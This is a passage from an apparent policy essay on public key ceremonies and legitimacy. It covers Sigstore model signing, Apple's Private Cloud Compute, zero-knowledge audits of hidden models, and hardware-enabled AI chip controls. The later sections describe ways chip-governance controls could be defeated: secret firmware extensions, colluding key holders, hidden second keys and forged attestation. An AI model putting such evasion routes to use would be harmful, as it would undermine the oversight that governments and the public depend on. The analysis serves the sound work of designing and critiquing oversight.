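A third explanation applies even if nobody watches closely. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that organisations adopt practices because society regards them as proper, and that doing so gives them legitimacy and makes them more likely to survive, whether or not the practices work. In one of their examples, a bus company has to serve its required routes even when they have few passengers.

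Such practices often conflict with daily work, and close inspection would reveal this. Organisations therefore tend to separate their official structure from what their staff actually do, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Hospitals, they write, "treat, not cure, patients" and try to ignore information on cure rates. Staff and outsiders assume everyone is acting in good faith. Accrediting agencies, trustees and governments accept credentials at face value, because inspection would imply somebody might be incompetent or dishonest.

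Meyer and Rowan expect this mostly in organisations whose output is hard to evaluate. The output of a trusted setup is especially hard to evaluate, because the setup is supposed to leave no copy of a secret anywhere. Their theory therefore predicts that projects will hold ceremonies because respectable projects do, and that the parts nobody sees will get less care.

Some of the record fits this prediction. Many organisers in Wang and colleagues' survey did not preserve their transcripts, though carelessness would explain this equally well. Other evidence counts against it. Electric Coin Company paid Derek Hinch to attack a replica of his own station, and IANA publishes the complete operating system it uses. An organisation that only wanted to look proper would have had little reason to do either.

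The theory also supports a more favourable view of organisers than the charge of "security theater" does. Meyer and Rowan say that the confidence created by ceremonial action "is in no way fraudulent", because it can commit the participants to making things work behind the scenes. A volunteer who has performed a role on camera may take it more seriously between ceremonies.

In *The Audit Society*, Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, makes a related argument about audits. He traces the rapid growth of auditing in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, when medical, environmental, teaching and many other kinds of audit joined financial ones. He attributes this growth to political demands and calls audits "rituals of verification" that do more to comfort the public than to inspect.

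If Power is right, people take comfort from a signed, clean report that they will probably never read, and organisations arrange their work to produce whatever records the auditors ask for. Maltby challenged this whole diagnosis in *There is no such thing as audit society* (2007). In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), Power answers critics with a model of the audit trail as a "formative process", in which keeping the trail is itself part of how auditing affects an organisation.

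Meyer and Rowan expect organisations to keep inspection to a minimum, whereas Power expects inspection to multiply. The root key ceremonies look closer to what Power expects, because an auditor, internal witnesses, outside volunteers and cameras all observe the same procedure. But a mismatched serial number in IANA's records can reveal tampering, so the records are not empty paperwork. Power's argument applies better to what leaves no record, such as the workings of the HSM. Sixteen clean audits of the ceremonies cannot establish that the HSM works as it should.

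### What to do about a mistake

These accounts imply conflicting advice for operators about mistakes. Suppose a witness at a key ceremony writes down the wrong serial number and corrects it ten minutes later, and the error never puts anything at risk.

Boyle's practice suggests publishing the error, because a record with no mistakes looks censored. Meyer and Rowan's theory suggests withholding it, because admitting it undermines the assumption that everyone involved is competent. For Chwe, the effect of publishing should depend on how people find out. A note deep in an annotated script is unlikely to change much, but an announcement at the start of the next broadcast would let every viewer know that the other viewers knew too. Power's argument implies that most people would care only whether the auditor recorded an exception.

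APNIC's advice contains the same tension. It tells operators to document every departure from the procedure but also warns that mistakes undermine trust in the signing. Both can be right if specialists and the general public react differently. A specialist can see that the wrong number was harmless and may be glad the operator reported it, but someone who doesn't know what the number is for learns only that the people guarding the internet's key made a mistake.

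The accounts also differ on whether anyone needs to watch. Chwe's theory implies that Ceremony 62 could have done little to coordinate people's beliefs if nobody had watched it. On Meyer and Rowan's theory, it could still have worked as long as the right people knew it had taken place. Most people who depend on the root key have probably never heard of the ceremonies. They rely on the key because their software does, so their reliance isn't evidence that the ceremonies made them trust it.

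### Experiments on open decisions

To test whether openness makes people accept a decision, researchers have varied how much people learn about it. *Does transparency generate legitimacy?* (de Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues, 2011) compared reactions to decisions made openly and behind closed doors. The same four researchers later published *When does transparency generate legitimacy?*, which reports vignette experiments about representatives making decisions in schools. In a vignette experiment, participants read short descriptions that differ in some detail, such as whether a meeting was open, and then give their opinion.

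One study found that transparency can increase people's acceptance of a procedure. But it calls the idea of a straightforward positive link "naïve" and describes the results of transparency reforms as rather unpredictable.

De Fine Licht and colleagues distinguish "fishbowl transparency", in which the public can see the whole process, from "transparency in rationale", in which decision-makers explain themselves afterward. They found that decision-makers who met in private could significantly improve a decision's legitimacy by justifying it carefully later. Full openness did better only if it showed people arguing respectfully and rationally. De Fine Licht's thesis, *Magic Wand or Pandora's Box?*, similarly concludes that justifications can work as well as more demanding kinds of transparency, or better.

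Transparency may also be less effective for decisions that trade off human life or well-being against other things, as de Fine Licht (2014) argues in *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects*. For example, people who watch a hospital board decide which treatments to stop funding may prefer that nobody make such trade-offs.

None of these experiments involved a cryptographic ceremony, and the differences are large. People watching a school board can judge whether its members listen to each other, but people watching a key ceremony mostly see others read out numbers and handle plastic bags, with no argument to judge. Participants in vignette experiments also react to a brief description of a decision, whereas the security of a key matters for years.

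Even so, the findings suggest that an organiser who wanted only acceptance might do better with a clear explanation than with hours of footage. This would be bad for security, because an explanation can be false, as Electric Coin Company's was when Zcash's transcript disappeared. Footage and transcripts are valuable mainly because experts can use them to detect false explanations, and they keep this value even if they don't affect public opinion.

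### People who dislike the result

An average effect on trust can hide opposite effects on different people. Experiments on political decisions repeatedly find that people consider a decision more legitimate when they like its outcome. Psychologists describe motivated scepticism, people's tendency to examine evidence more critically when it supports a conclusion they dislike.

Suppose half of a country's voters chose the winner of an election and half chose the loser. After seeing a recording of the key ceremony, the winner's supporters trust the count 10 points more on a 100-point scale, and the loser's supporters, who watched it for faults, trust it 10 points less. A study that reported only the average would show no effect, even though the recording made the disagreement worse. The reaction of the loser's supporters also matters more for legitimacy, because most of the winner's supporters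 would have accepted the result anyway.

The size of this problem depends on the ceremony. Replacing the root key creates no obvious losers, and in a currency's trusted setup all honest users want the secret destroyed, but an election always has a losing side. In Estonia, the choice between paper and internet voting had begun to follow party lines, so supporters and opponents of internet voting could easily draw different conclusions from the same 20 hours of video.

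A direct test of a ceremony's effect would randomly assign people to read an explanation, watch a recording, do both or do neither. Some recordings should show a fault, such as a broken seal that everyone on screen ignores. If trust rose by the same amount whether or not the seal was intact, the ceremony would be persuading people without helping them judge whether it was done properly. The researchers would also need to report results separately for people who wanted the ceremony to succeed and people who did not.

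### A public ceremony with a secret reputation

Openness can't reassure people who don't know about it. A month after IANA broadcast Ceremony 62, the technology news site The Stack ran *Key change* (Branscombe, 2026), an article about the coming change of key. Its headline describes a "covert process", and the line below it refers to "the secret group that keeps the internet secure". The photograph above the text, credited to IANA, shows the participants in Ceremony 62.

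One headline doesn't measure public opinion, and editors have a reason to make a routine procedure sound mysterious. But The Stack is written for people who work in technology, who are more likely than most to know that anyone can watch. The locked rooms, safes and smartcards may also make the procedure seem secret, and an official photograph of them can look like a rare glimpse inside.

For Chwe's mechanism to work, people would have to know that others knew the ceremony was public, however large the audience was. Every article that describes the ceremony as secret makes this less likely, even among people who watched the broadcast, since they may assume that few others did.

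### Watching and relying on someone who watched

Most people will never watch a key ceremony, and most of those who do could not recognise a serious fault. How much viewers should learn from watching depends on how likely they are to notice one.

If f is the chance of a fault before the ceremony and d is the chance that a watcher would notice and report it, then the chance that there was a fault after all, given that the watcher reported nothing, is

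f(1 − d) / (f(1 − d) + 1 − f)

The following figures are invented. They assume that f is 10 percent and that nobody reports a fault that isn't there.

| Who watched and reported nothing wrong | Chance that they would have reported a fault | Remaining chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 10% |
| One viewer without training | 2% | 9.8% |
| One honest expert | 70% | 3.2% |
| Three honest experts who miss faults independently | 97.3% | 0.3% |

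The untrained viewer has learned almost nothing. If their confidence in the ceremony rises from 90 to 95 percent, nearly all the increase comes from the performance, not from what they could check. They would have better grounds for confidence if they had skipped the ceremony and heard that three competent people had watched it and found no fault. For a fault that nobody in the room could detect, such as a rigged random number generator inside the HSM, every row of the table would show 10 percent.

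Boyle held that a good witness must know the subject and report faithfully. A delegate for the public must also be able to reach the public. An expert who notices a fault but has signed a confidentiality agreement, or whom no journalist will quote, doesn't protect the public. The 70 percent in the table therefore has to be the combined probability that a delegate notices the fault, is willing to report it and gets people to hear about it. Probabilities of 90, 90 and 86 percent for those three steps would multiply to about 70 percent.

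People also disagree about who is faithful. Boyle could name Oxford professors as witnesses because his readers already respected them. Some of Zcash's users might have found Edward Snowden more convincing than any professor, while people who consider him a traitor would not. Greg Slepak objected that the whole world had to believe six people, partly because one man had picked all six. If each group that relies on a ceremony could choose its own observer, the groups would not have to agree on whom to trust. A losing party's voters might dismiss a clean report from the election authority but accept the same report from an expert their own party had sent, especially one who had hoped to find a fault.

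## Ceremonies already used in AI infrastructure

AI companies already use ceremonies and the cryptography behind them, but none of the existing systems was built for public oversight of AI. Sigstore, a free service for signing software, created its root keys in a broadcast ceremony in 2021, and publishers can now use it to sign AI models. Apple holds a ceremony to certify the servers that run some of its AI features. Researchers have also designed audits of hidden models. These audits are still prototypes, and some depend on a trusted setup.

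### Five key holders on a live stream

When the Linux Foundation announced Sigstore, it said that very few open-source projects sign their releases, largely because maintainers find it hard to protect keys, replace stolen ones and tell users which to trust. With Sigstore, they don't have to keep a key. The developer's computer makes a new key pair, the developer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate linking the public key to that account. The computer then signs the software, and a public log records the signature.

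Users still need to know that the certificate came from the real Sigstore, so they rely on a root file that identifies the genuine keys of the certificate authority and the log. Five people can sign this file, each with a key on a hardware token, and Sigstore requires three signatures by default.

Sigstore's *A New Kind of Trust Root* set out the plan for the first ceremony, on 18 June 2021. The five key holders would create their keys on a live stream and publish the public halves on GitHub, where viewers could check them as they appeared. They would then sign the first root file, and viewers would verify the signatures and spread copies. The organisers offered prizes and suggested tweeting the file's hash or putting it on a blockchain. The copies would expose any later substitution, as with Zcash's hash chain in 2016. Sigstore confirmed afterward that the key holders had signed the file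 that day.

Two of Sigstore's five root keyholders worked for Red Hat and the others for Google, New York University and Purdue University, so no single employer's staff could sign alone. Sigstore chose all five for their experience in its own community. They could stop each other from misusing the root, but they did not represent the people who would rely on it.

The organisers of Sigstore's signing ceremonies planned to meet live every four months and to replace key holders after about 18 months on average. *root signing*, the public repository for the ceremonies, records that Luke Hinds, who started the project, left the group in July 2022. Key holders did not have to gather for later signings. The instructions in Sigstore's *EXISTING SIGNER* tell them to run a script on their own computers when prompted in a chat channel. The repository has a dated folder for each ceremony and keeps the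 ones that produced invalid files in a folder called "defunct". Outsiders probably lost little when signing became remote, since they can still check the signatures, which are better evidence than footage of someone touching a hardware token.

### One model, from hash to check

A laboratory might publish a model as three files: the weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), a configuration file, and a tokenizer, which splits text into pieces the model can process. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, recommends signing them with a format from the Open Source Security Foundation. The software hashes each file and lists the hashes in a manifest. An employee logs in to Sigstore, and their computer signs the manifest. Sigstore's log records the signature and returns a timestamp and a proof that the entry is in the log.

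When a hospital later downloads the model, its software should check the files against the manifest, as CoSAI describes, and make four more checks that the security company Evertrust lists in a guide to Sigstore.

| Check | What would make it fail |
|---|---|
| Each file has the hash in the manifest | Someone changed the weights after the laboratory signed them |
| The signature fits the manifest | Someone edited the list of hashes |
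| The certificate leads back to Sigstore's root | An attacker issued a certificate of their own |
| The account is one that the hospital accepts | A stranger signed the model from another account |
| The log entry dates from before the certificate expired | Someone used an old key later |

The timestamp is necessary because the certificate will usually have expired by the time anyone downloads the model.

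If all five checks pass, the hospital knows which account signed these exact files, but not whether the model is safe. CoSAI states that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. Every check would still pass if a laboratory signed a model that it had trained to give dangerous advice, or if an attacker took over the employee's account and signed a model with it.

A publisher can also sign claims about the model, such as a test score. The signature shows who made the claim, and if the claim is false, CoSAI's remedy is for users to stop trusting its author. Outside testers can sign their own claims about the same files, so the hospital could rely on a tester it chooses instead of the laboratory.

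NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. The OpenSSF format also accepts ordinary long-lived keys, so a signed model may not depend on Sigstore's five key holders. More importantly, only people who receive the files can check the signature, so signing does not help someone who uses a chatbot through a company's website.

### Apple's server ceremony

Apple has tried to give users some assurance about what runs on the servers of Private Cloud Compute, its service for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Apple promises that not even its own staff can read these requests. The device encrypts each request so that only certain servers with an Apple certificate can decrypt it, but this doesn't protect users if Apple certifies a rigged server.

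Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how the company inspects a server before issuing a certificate for keys tied to the server's security chip. During manufacturing, Apple takes high-resolution images of the components, seals the server and activates a switch that detects tampering. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams compare data about it from independent sources. A "third-party observer not affiliated with Apple" monitors the process.

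The last stage is a key ceremony. EY's *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026), an audit by the accounting firm Ernst & Young, states that members of three separate Apple teams must take part. One ceremony can cover thousands of servers, so software performs most of the steps. The participants first confirm that they have an approved version of this software. The software then runs five checks on every server. Another control confirms that the offline HSMs have issued no certificates between ceremonies. ICANN's participants examine their HSMs' logs for the same reason.

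EY concluded that Apple's controls were effective from May 2025 to April 2026. It gave no opinion on the performance or integrity of Apple's AI services, and it did not examine physical security at the three outside companies that house some of the servers. Anyone can read the report, but a notice at the front forbids outsiders from relying on it and requires them to agree not to mention EY in connection with the report in any public document.

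Outside researchers can inspect the software much more freely. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for running a slightly modified version of a server's software on a Mac. Researchers can download each release, check the public log of releases and read the source code of some components. Apple pays up to $1 million for reports of serious flaws. Users benefit from this work because their phones send data only to servers whose software matches an entry in the log.

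The hardware is harder to check from outside. *Security Research on Private Cloud Compute* (2024), a blog post named after Apple's announcement, quotes a commenter called mike_hearn, who points out that Apple could certify a key it had generated outside any real server. The phone would accept the certificate, and nobody could detect the fraud remotely. Apple both makes the processors and operates them. With ordinary rented servers, different companies do these jobs, so the operator can't forge the processor's credentials.

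Apple's expansion of Private Cloud Compute in June 2026 partly answers this objection. Apple began running some requests on Google servers with Intel and NVIDIA processors, as Google's *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) announced. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, at least two independent vendors must vouch for the software on any component there that could leak user data. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the hardware. A forger would therefore need help from a second company. But Apple alone still approves the software, and it planned to phase in the full protections over a summer preview.

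### Who chooses the observer

The public can't judge whether Apple's observer is skilled and honest, because Apple's description neither names the observer nor gives any findings. Mike_hearn doubted that the observer would be willing and able to shut the service down. Apple also commissioned the EY audit. Professional rules require EY to be independent, and it has a reputation to protect, but an auditor who reports a serious fault risks losing a client.

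The root key ceremonies are much more open. IANA archives the broadcasts, and a participant described the ceremonies in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025). But ICANN decides who becomes a cryptographic officer, and Sigstore also picked its own key holders. A publicly chosen observer would be appointed by, for example, a parliament, a privacy regulator or a consumer group, and would have the right to publish their findings.

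The company's choice might still be better at spotting faults. Suppose its observer would notice a fault 90 percent of the time but report it publicly in only half of those cases, while the public's observer would notice it 60 percent of the time and report it in 95 percent of those cases. The public would then hear about the fault 45 percent of the time from the company's observer and 57 percent of the time from its own. If both attended and worked independently, the figure would rise to 76 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why admitting a second observer could be more useful than arguing over who is better qualified. Apple would have reason to worry about observers who might leak security details.

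### Proofs about hidden weights

A developer could instead prove facts about a model without letting anyone into its data centre. It first publishes a commitment to the weights.

Suppose a tiny model has two secret weights, 3 and 5. It multiplies its first input by 3 and its second by 5, then adds the results. The developer publishes 3G and 5G as commitments to the weights. For the inputs 2 and 4, the model's output is 26, which is 4 modulo 11. Anyone can check that 2 × 3G + 4 × 5G equals 4G, so the committed weights must have produced that output. Real systems also mix random numbers into the commitments, because weights are often small enough to guess.

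Neural networks also contain steps that are not simple sums, such as choosing the larger of two numbers. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) turns this step into conditions that a zero-knowledge proof can enforce. To prove that c is the larger of a and b, the developer shows that (c − a)(c − b) is zero, so c must be a or b, and that neither c − a nor c − b is negative. For 7 and 4, the answer 7 passes, but 4 fails because 4 − 7 is negative. A model requires a huge number of such conditions, and leaving one out could let a false claim pass, as happened in Zcash's Orchard pool.

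ZKAudit works in two stages. First, the developer commits to the training data and the final weights, and proves that training on this data produced these weights. Someone can then ask a question about the data or weights, such as whether the data includes a particular copyrighted work. The developer publishes the answer with a proof that it is correct for the committed data and weights.

One version of ZKAudit needs a powers-of-tau string from a trusted setup, though another version needs no such setup. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues propose reusing a string from a public setup that had more than 75 participants at the time, and the same string works for every audit. If all the participants had kept their secrets and shared them with the developer, the developer could forge an audit. But an AI company that reuses an old public string did not choose the people who made it, so outsiders have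 one less reason to be suspicious than if the company had run its own ceremony.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation needed to prove the training. ZKAudit was tested on small recommender systems and MobileNet v2, an image classifier with a few million weights. The estimated cost of an audit was as low as $10 for a recommender and $108 for an image classifier. But proving one training step on a single image took at least 47.5 seconds. At that rate, one pass through a million images would take one machine about a year and a half. ZKAudit also reveals the model's architecture and can't detect poisoned training data.

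The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) still describes recent proofs of training as a beginning. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by proving the model's test score instead of its training. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. The developer then proves the model's score. The auditor could test how well the model predicts text or whether it refuses harmful requests.

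| System | What the developer proves | Model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKAudit | One training step on one image | MobileNet v2 | 47.5 to 328 seconds, depending on precision |
| Kaizen, as cited by Liang and colleagues | One training step | VGG-11, an image classifier | About 15 minutes |
| zkLLMPoT | A test score (main operations only) | Language models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights | 41 to 59 seconds |
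| zkLLMPoT | A test score (main operations only) | A language model with 13 billion weights | 131 seconds |

The rows are not directly comparable, because a test needs much less computation than training. Liang and colleagues also timed the main operations separately, so a complete audit would take longer. Even so, proving something about a language model with billions of weights now looks possible.

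A valid proof could still mislead people. The developer proves the score of a copy with rounded weights, which may behave slightly differently from the original. The proof also doesn't show that customers get the committed model, unless the developer attaches a proof to each answer, as some other systems allow. And a proof that a model passed an easy test is still valid, so the public would have to trust whoever set the questions.

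### Proving that a person did the typing

In *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation*, Condrey (2026) proposes a ceremony whose contributors would include some of the people affected. Condrey, who works for the company Writerslogic, wants writers to be able to prove that a human composed a text without revealing how they typed, since typing patterns can indicate illness or stress. Software on the writer's computer records their typing rhythm and revisions, and every 30 seconds it creates a proof that both fall within the normal human range. Creating the proofs for an hour of writing took 23.4 seconds of computation on a recent Apple processor.

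The proofs use Groth16. An existing powers-of-tau string would serve for the first phase of the setup, so only the second would need a new ceremony. Condrey estimates that each contributor would take eight minutes, so at least 50 could take part in a day, and suggests recruiting publishers, universities, civil-society auditors and cryptography researchers. Repeating the ceremony every 12 to 24 months would keep up with gradual changes in how people type. If every contributor colluded, they could certify machine-written text as human-written.

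Cheaters would probably have easier options, though. In Condrey's simulations, the basic program accepted nearly all fake sessions from attackers who knew its rules or could test their fakes against it. Extra statistical checks reduced the attackers' estimated success rate to less than one in a trillion, but nobody has yet tested those checks against real attackers. The system also doesn't stop writers from mixing their own paragraphs with passages from an AI model.

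Adding those checks changes the program, so the organisers would need to repeat the second phase. Another problem is that older people and people with motor impairments may type outside the range that counts as human. Condrey suggests setting separate ranges for different groups, which would require one ceremony per group.

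## Whether a ceremony could make AI oversight legitimate

Condrey's ceremony would certify one kind of proof about one kind of text. Other researchers want to build cryptographic controls into the chips that train and run AI models. Whoever held the keys to those controls could set rules for the whole industry, so people would have much more reason to care how the holders created the keys and when they used them.

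### Keys that could switch off a chip

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a hardened security module on every high-performance AI chip for data centres. The module would stop the chip from working unless the chip had up-to-date firmware (the low-level software that controls a device) and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically, and could let it lapse if a smuggler obtained the chip. According to *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024), some existing chips could support a basic version within a year.

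An operating licence lets its issuer turn off a customer's chip, even though CNAS says such controls don't require secret monitoring or back doors. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that governments could abuse licences that apply to individual devices. A ceremony would not help much, because a regulator renewing licences for a million chips every three months would make four million signatures a year, and nobody could watch them all.

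In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin proposes that industrial AI hardware should stop unless three major international bodies, at least one of them unconnected to any military, all sign a message each week. The same signatures would work for every device, so the bodies could not stop one company's chips without stopping all the others. Buterin wants to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two in an emergency. But because all three must sign, the same shutdown would happen if one body lost its key, as one trustee did in the cryptographers' election.

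The most detailed plans are for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne et al., 2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure that contains the AI chip and a second chip, the guarantee processor, which can inspect all the data going in and out. The guarantee processor can sign claims about what the AI chip has done and enforce rules, such as blocking the training of a very large model that has not passed certain safety tests. Whoever approves its firmware can change the rules, and the paper leaves open who that should be, with options ranging from the chip's owner to a quorum of states.

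For an international agreement, Aarne and Petrie suggest a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, whose public keys would go into each device during assembly. All of them would have to sign any new firmware. Each version would expire after perhaps three months, so nobody could keep using old rules. If the approvers could not agree on a new version, some fraction of them could extend the current one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) mentions a narrower arrangement in which several parties would have to sign before anyone could start a frontier training run.

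| Proposal | Who signs | What the signatures allow |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | The manufacturer or a regulator | A chip keeps running until its next renewal |
| *d/acc* | Three international bodies, all required | All industrial AI chips run for another week |
| Aarne and Petrie | All approvers, or k of n | Chips accept new rules for about three months |
| *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* | Several parties | A frontier training run begins |

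Aarne and Petrie work out which signatures a device should accept on updates, but they do not propose creating the keys or signing updates in public. Buterin comes closer by suggesting that the hardware could require proof that the signers had published their signatures on a blockchain. The idea that a public ceremony could make such keys acceptable is therefore a hypothesis, and the only evidence for it comes from ceremonies held for other purposes.

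### Keys that vouch for measurements

A treaty might limit how much computation a developer can use to train a model. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how chips could keep count. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends its results to another, which performs 1,000 more and sends its results back. If each chip kept a single running total, the first would add the 3,000 it received to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. Each chip therefore keeps a separate count for every chip that contributed, which gives the correct total of 3,000. The finished model comes with a signed certificate listing the counts.

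An inspector can rely on the certificate only if no copy of the device's private key exists outside the device. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), a paper on the protected areas inside processors, lists this among the assumptions users must make about the manufacturer. A manufacturer with copies of the keys could sign false measurements on an ordinary computer. No one could hold a ceremony for each of millions of devices. A ceremony could cover the key that certifies genuine devices, as at Apple, but witnesses would still not know what had happened inside each device.

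Proofs about hidden models may depend on a third kind of secret, the toxic waste from a trusted setup. Ceremonies suit this secret best because an oversight body could let anyone contribute to the setup or reuse an old public string, and the contributors would have no continuing power over anyone. A firmware key is much harder to make acceptable because its holders must keep using it on other people's machines.

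### Nine holders

In a hypothetical case, three rival countries agree to use the same firmware rules on all their large AI chips. Each country supplies a government agency, a company and a civil-society group. Each of these nine bodies holds a share of the signing key, and any five together can sign.

Five colluding holders could approve firmware that slowed down the type of chip most common in one country. Of the 126 possible groups of five, 18 leave out one of the three countries entirely. Holders from A and B could therefore change the rules for C without any holder from C taking part.

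If five holders lost their shares, the other four could not sign, and the chips would stop when the firmware expired. Five holders could also stop the chips on purpose by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie write that a state needs n − k votes to block a change alone. That formula gives four here, but blocking takes five, because if only four refused, the other five could still sign.

The countries could require at least one signature from each of them. This rules out the 18 groups and leaves 108, but it also lets each country's three holders veto a decision by all refusing to sign.

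The holders might well act together, since governments can put pressure on companies and charities. Suppose each holder independently has a 10 percent chance of being willing to collude. The chance that at least five of the nine are willing is about 0.09 percent. If every holder instead follows its government, and each government independently has a 10 percent chance of being willing, the chance rises to 2.8 percent, because two governments are enough. Requiring a signature from every country lowers it to 0.1 percent, because all three governments would have to agree, but three holders, one per country, would provide the same protection.

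Five holders could also use an update to remove the other four from the list of approvers. Petrie and Aarne would allow an update to change which parties approve future updates and how many of them must sign. Every chip would accept the five holders' update because its signatures would be valid.

Petrie and Aarne also suggest requiring more signatures for some types of update. If changes to the list needed eight signatures, five holders could not take over, but any two who lost their shares or refused to sign could block any replacement. The rule would also have to be in a part of the device that ordinary updates can't alter, so the holders might be unable to fix a flaw found there.

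### What a broadcast would show

Viewers would learn different things from the event that created the key and from the later signings.

| Event | What viewers could confirm | What they would have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Key creation | All nine holders attended, and the public key on screen matches the one in the chips | The HSMs chose unpredictable numbers, and nobody kept an extra copy |
| Later signing | Five or more holders signed the hash on screen | The firmware does what its authors claim, and no holder has signed anything else in secret |

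Some approvers could defeat the agreement by signing in secret. Aarne and Petrie describe a case where all the approvers sign a stricter set of rules, then a few of them secretly extend the old version and keep using it in some of their data centres. The devices there could not detect that newer rules existed. This could happen if the system accepted an extension with fewer signatures than a new version needs.

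Petrie and Aarne note that it is easy to prove that someone signed an update, but that proving someone did not would probably take evidence from every device that contains the private key. A ceremony could supply some of this evidence. Suppose each holder's share stays in a sealed HSM with a counter that only goes up. If one counter read 12 at the end of the last ceremony and reads 13 at the start of the next, someone has used that HSM in between. But the check fails if a holder has a copy of the share elsewhere.

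### What rivals could gain from meeting

A country that installs stricter rules before its rivals do puts itself at a disadvantage. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that delays installing an update until everyone else has done so, and is then the only one able to break the new rules. Each country therefore wants to know that the others have agreed to the same file, and that they all know this about each other. Chwe thinks public rituals create this kind of shared knowledge. If all nine holders read out the hash in one room, nobody can show one version to A and another to B. An online log that all three countries monitored could achieve the same thing more cheaply. Neither the reading nor the log would show that anyone had installed the update, so the devices would have to report that themselves.

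A ceremony would also make refusals visible. ICANN's volunteers can refuse, but only by putting DNSSEC at risk for everyone. The nine holders would face a similar problem if their refusal shut down every AI chip, including those hospitals relied on. Aarne and Petrie suggest permanent baseline rules that would still let small clusters run anything and let people use models the authorities had already approved. The holders could then block new frontier training without interrupting existing services, which would make their threat to refuse more credible. Aarne and Petrie expect the baseline to be very difficult to build into early versions.

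If a model later caused a disaster, investigators could use the record to find out who had approved the rules used to train it and what the holders had said at the time. They would learn more if each holder had a separate key, as in Petrie and Aarne's design, where the device counts valid signatures from named signers. When holders split a single key into shares, the finished signature can look the same whichever five holders produced it.

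The broadcast would also make it harder to replace the key secretly. Buyers could read the public key from their own chips and compare it with the one in the recording. An organiser could replace the key only by altering chips that many people already owned, or by getting enough holders to sign an update that changed the key.

These benefits go mainly to governments, which can send experts with their own equipment. A government that distrusts the other two could learn a lot from such an event. Members of the public would mostly rely on the experts' account, and the experiments on open decisions give little reason to expect that the footage would persuade them.

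### A number that nobody can read

Suppose the firmware lets anyone train a model with up to 10²⁶ operations, and somebody changes the limit to 10²⁷. Witnesses can't tell the limit from the hash of either version, so nine people could attend a correctly run ceremony and approve a limit ten times higher than the one they had agreed to.

The organisers could reduce this problem by publishing the source code several weeks in advance, with a deterministic build. Each holder would compile the code on its own computers and bring a printout of the hash. If all nine printouts match the hash on the screen, a viewer with no training can conclude that nine organisations, several of which distrust each other, compiled the published code into the same file. A viewer who trusts only one of the nine still has a reason to believe that the file came from that code.

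But the source code itself could contain a few lines that put one country at a disadvantage. The rivals' experts would have a strong motive to look for such lines, and the notice period would give them time to do so. Citizens would still be relying on experts, so the arrangement would fail the German court's test for elections.

Early publication is also dangerous when an update fixes a security flaw, because attackers could read the fix and exploit the flaw before anyone installed it. Zcash's developers hid a repair for this reason. The nine holders could have a separate emergency procedure in which they all examine the code in private and sign a version that expires after 30 days. The chips would stop accepting that code after 30 days unless the holders had published it and approved it at an ordinary ceremony.

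### Chips that obey another key

A manufacturer could build devices that accepted a second, secret key as well as the public key from the ceremony. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states might spend billions of dollars to subvert verification. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, and think hidden weaknesses in physical defences might be even harder to notice.

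Most of the proposed remedies involve the factories. Each bloc would keep a representative on site, and cameras would run continuously. Devices would go to randomly chosen testing centres, run by someone other than the manufacturer. Testers would also examine about one device in a thousand in great detail, including by imaging the chip. If they examine a fraction p of the devices and n devices are compromised, the chance of examining at least one compromised device is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

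| Dishonest devices | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

Sampling therefore works well against a state that needs thousands of rigged chips to train a large model in secret, provided the testers can recognise a rigged chip. It offers poor protection against theft because, as Aarne and Petrie point out, an attacker might need only one compromised device to extract a powerful model.

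They also suggest that two rival blocs could each design and build a guarantee processor, and every device could contain both. The device would lock if the two processors gave different outputs, so a back door in one would be useless without a matching back door in the other. A country outside both blocs could rely on the device as long as it believed the blocs would not collude. The blocs would still have to agree on an enclosure to protect the part that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie propose nesting several enclosures, each from a different bloc.

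These measures would do more than a ceremony to show that the chips respond only to the published key. Inspectors could also look for violations without relying on the key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives two examples, counting the chips in a building and re-running a declared piece of work to see whether the result is the same. Like Zcash's turnstile, such checks can reveal cheating whatever its cause.

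### Who picks the holders

If the body that wanted to control AI chips also picked the nine holders, as Wilcox and ICANN picked theirs, critics could reasonably dismiss the holders as its friends.

The obvious reply is to let opponents choose the holders. In the example, each country already appoints three holders whom its rivals can't remove. Within each country, the opposition parties in parliament could appoint the civil-society group, and the law could prevent the government from dismissing it. The group would then be more likely to speak up about a fault and harder for the government to control.

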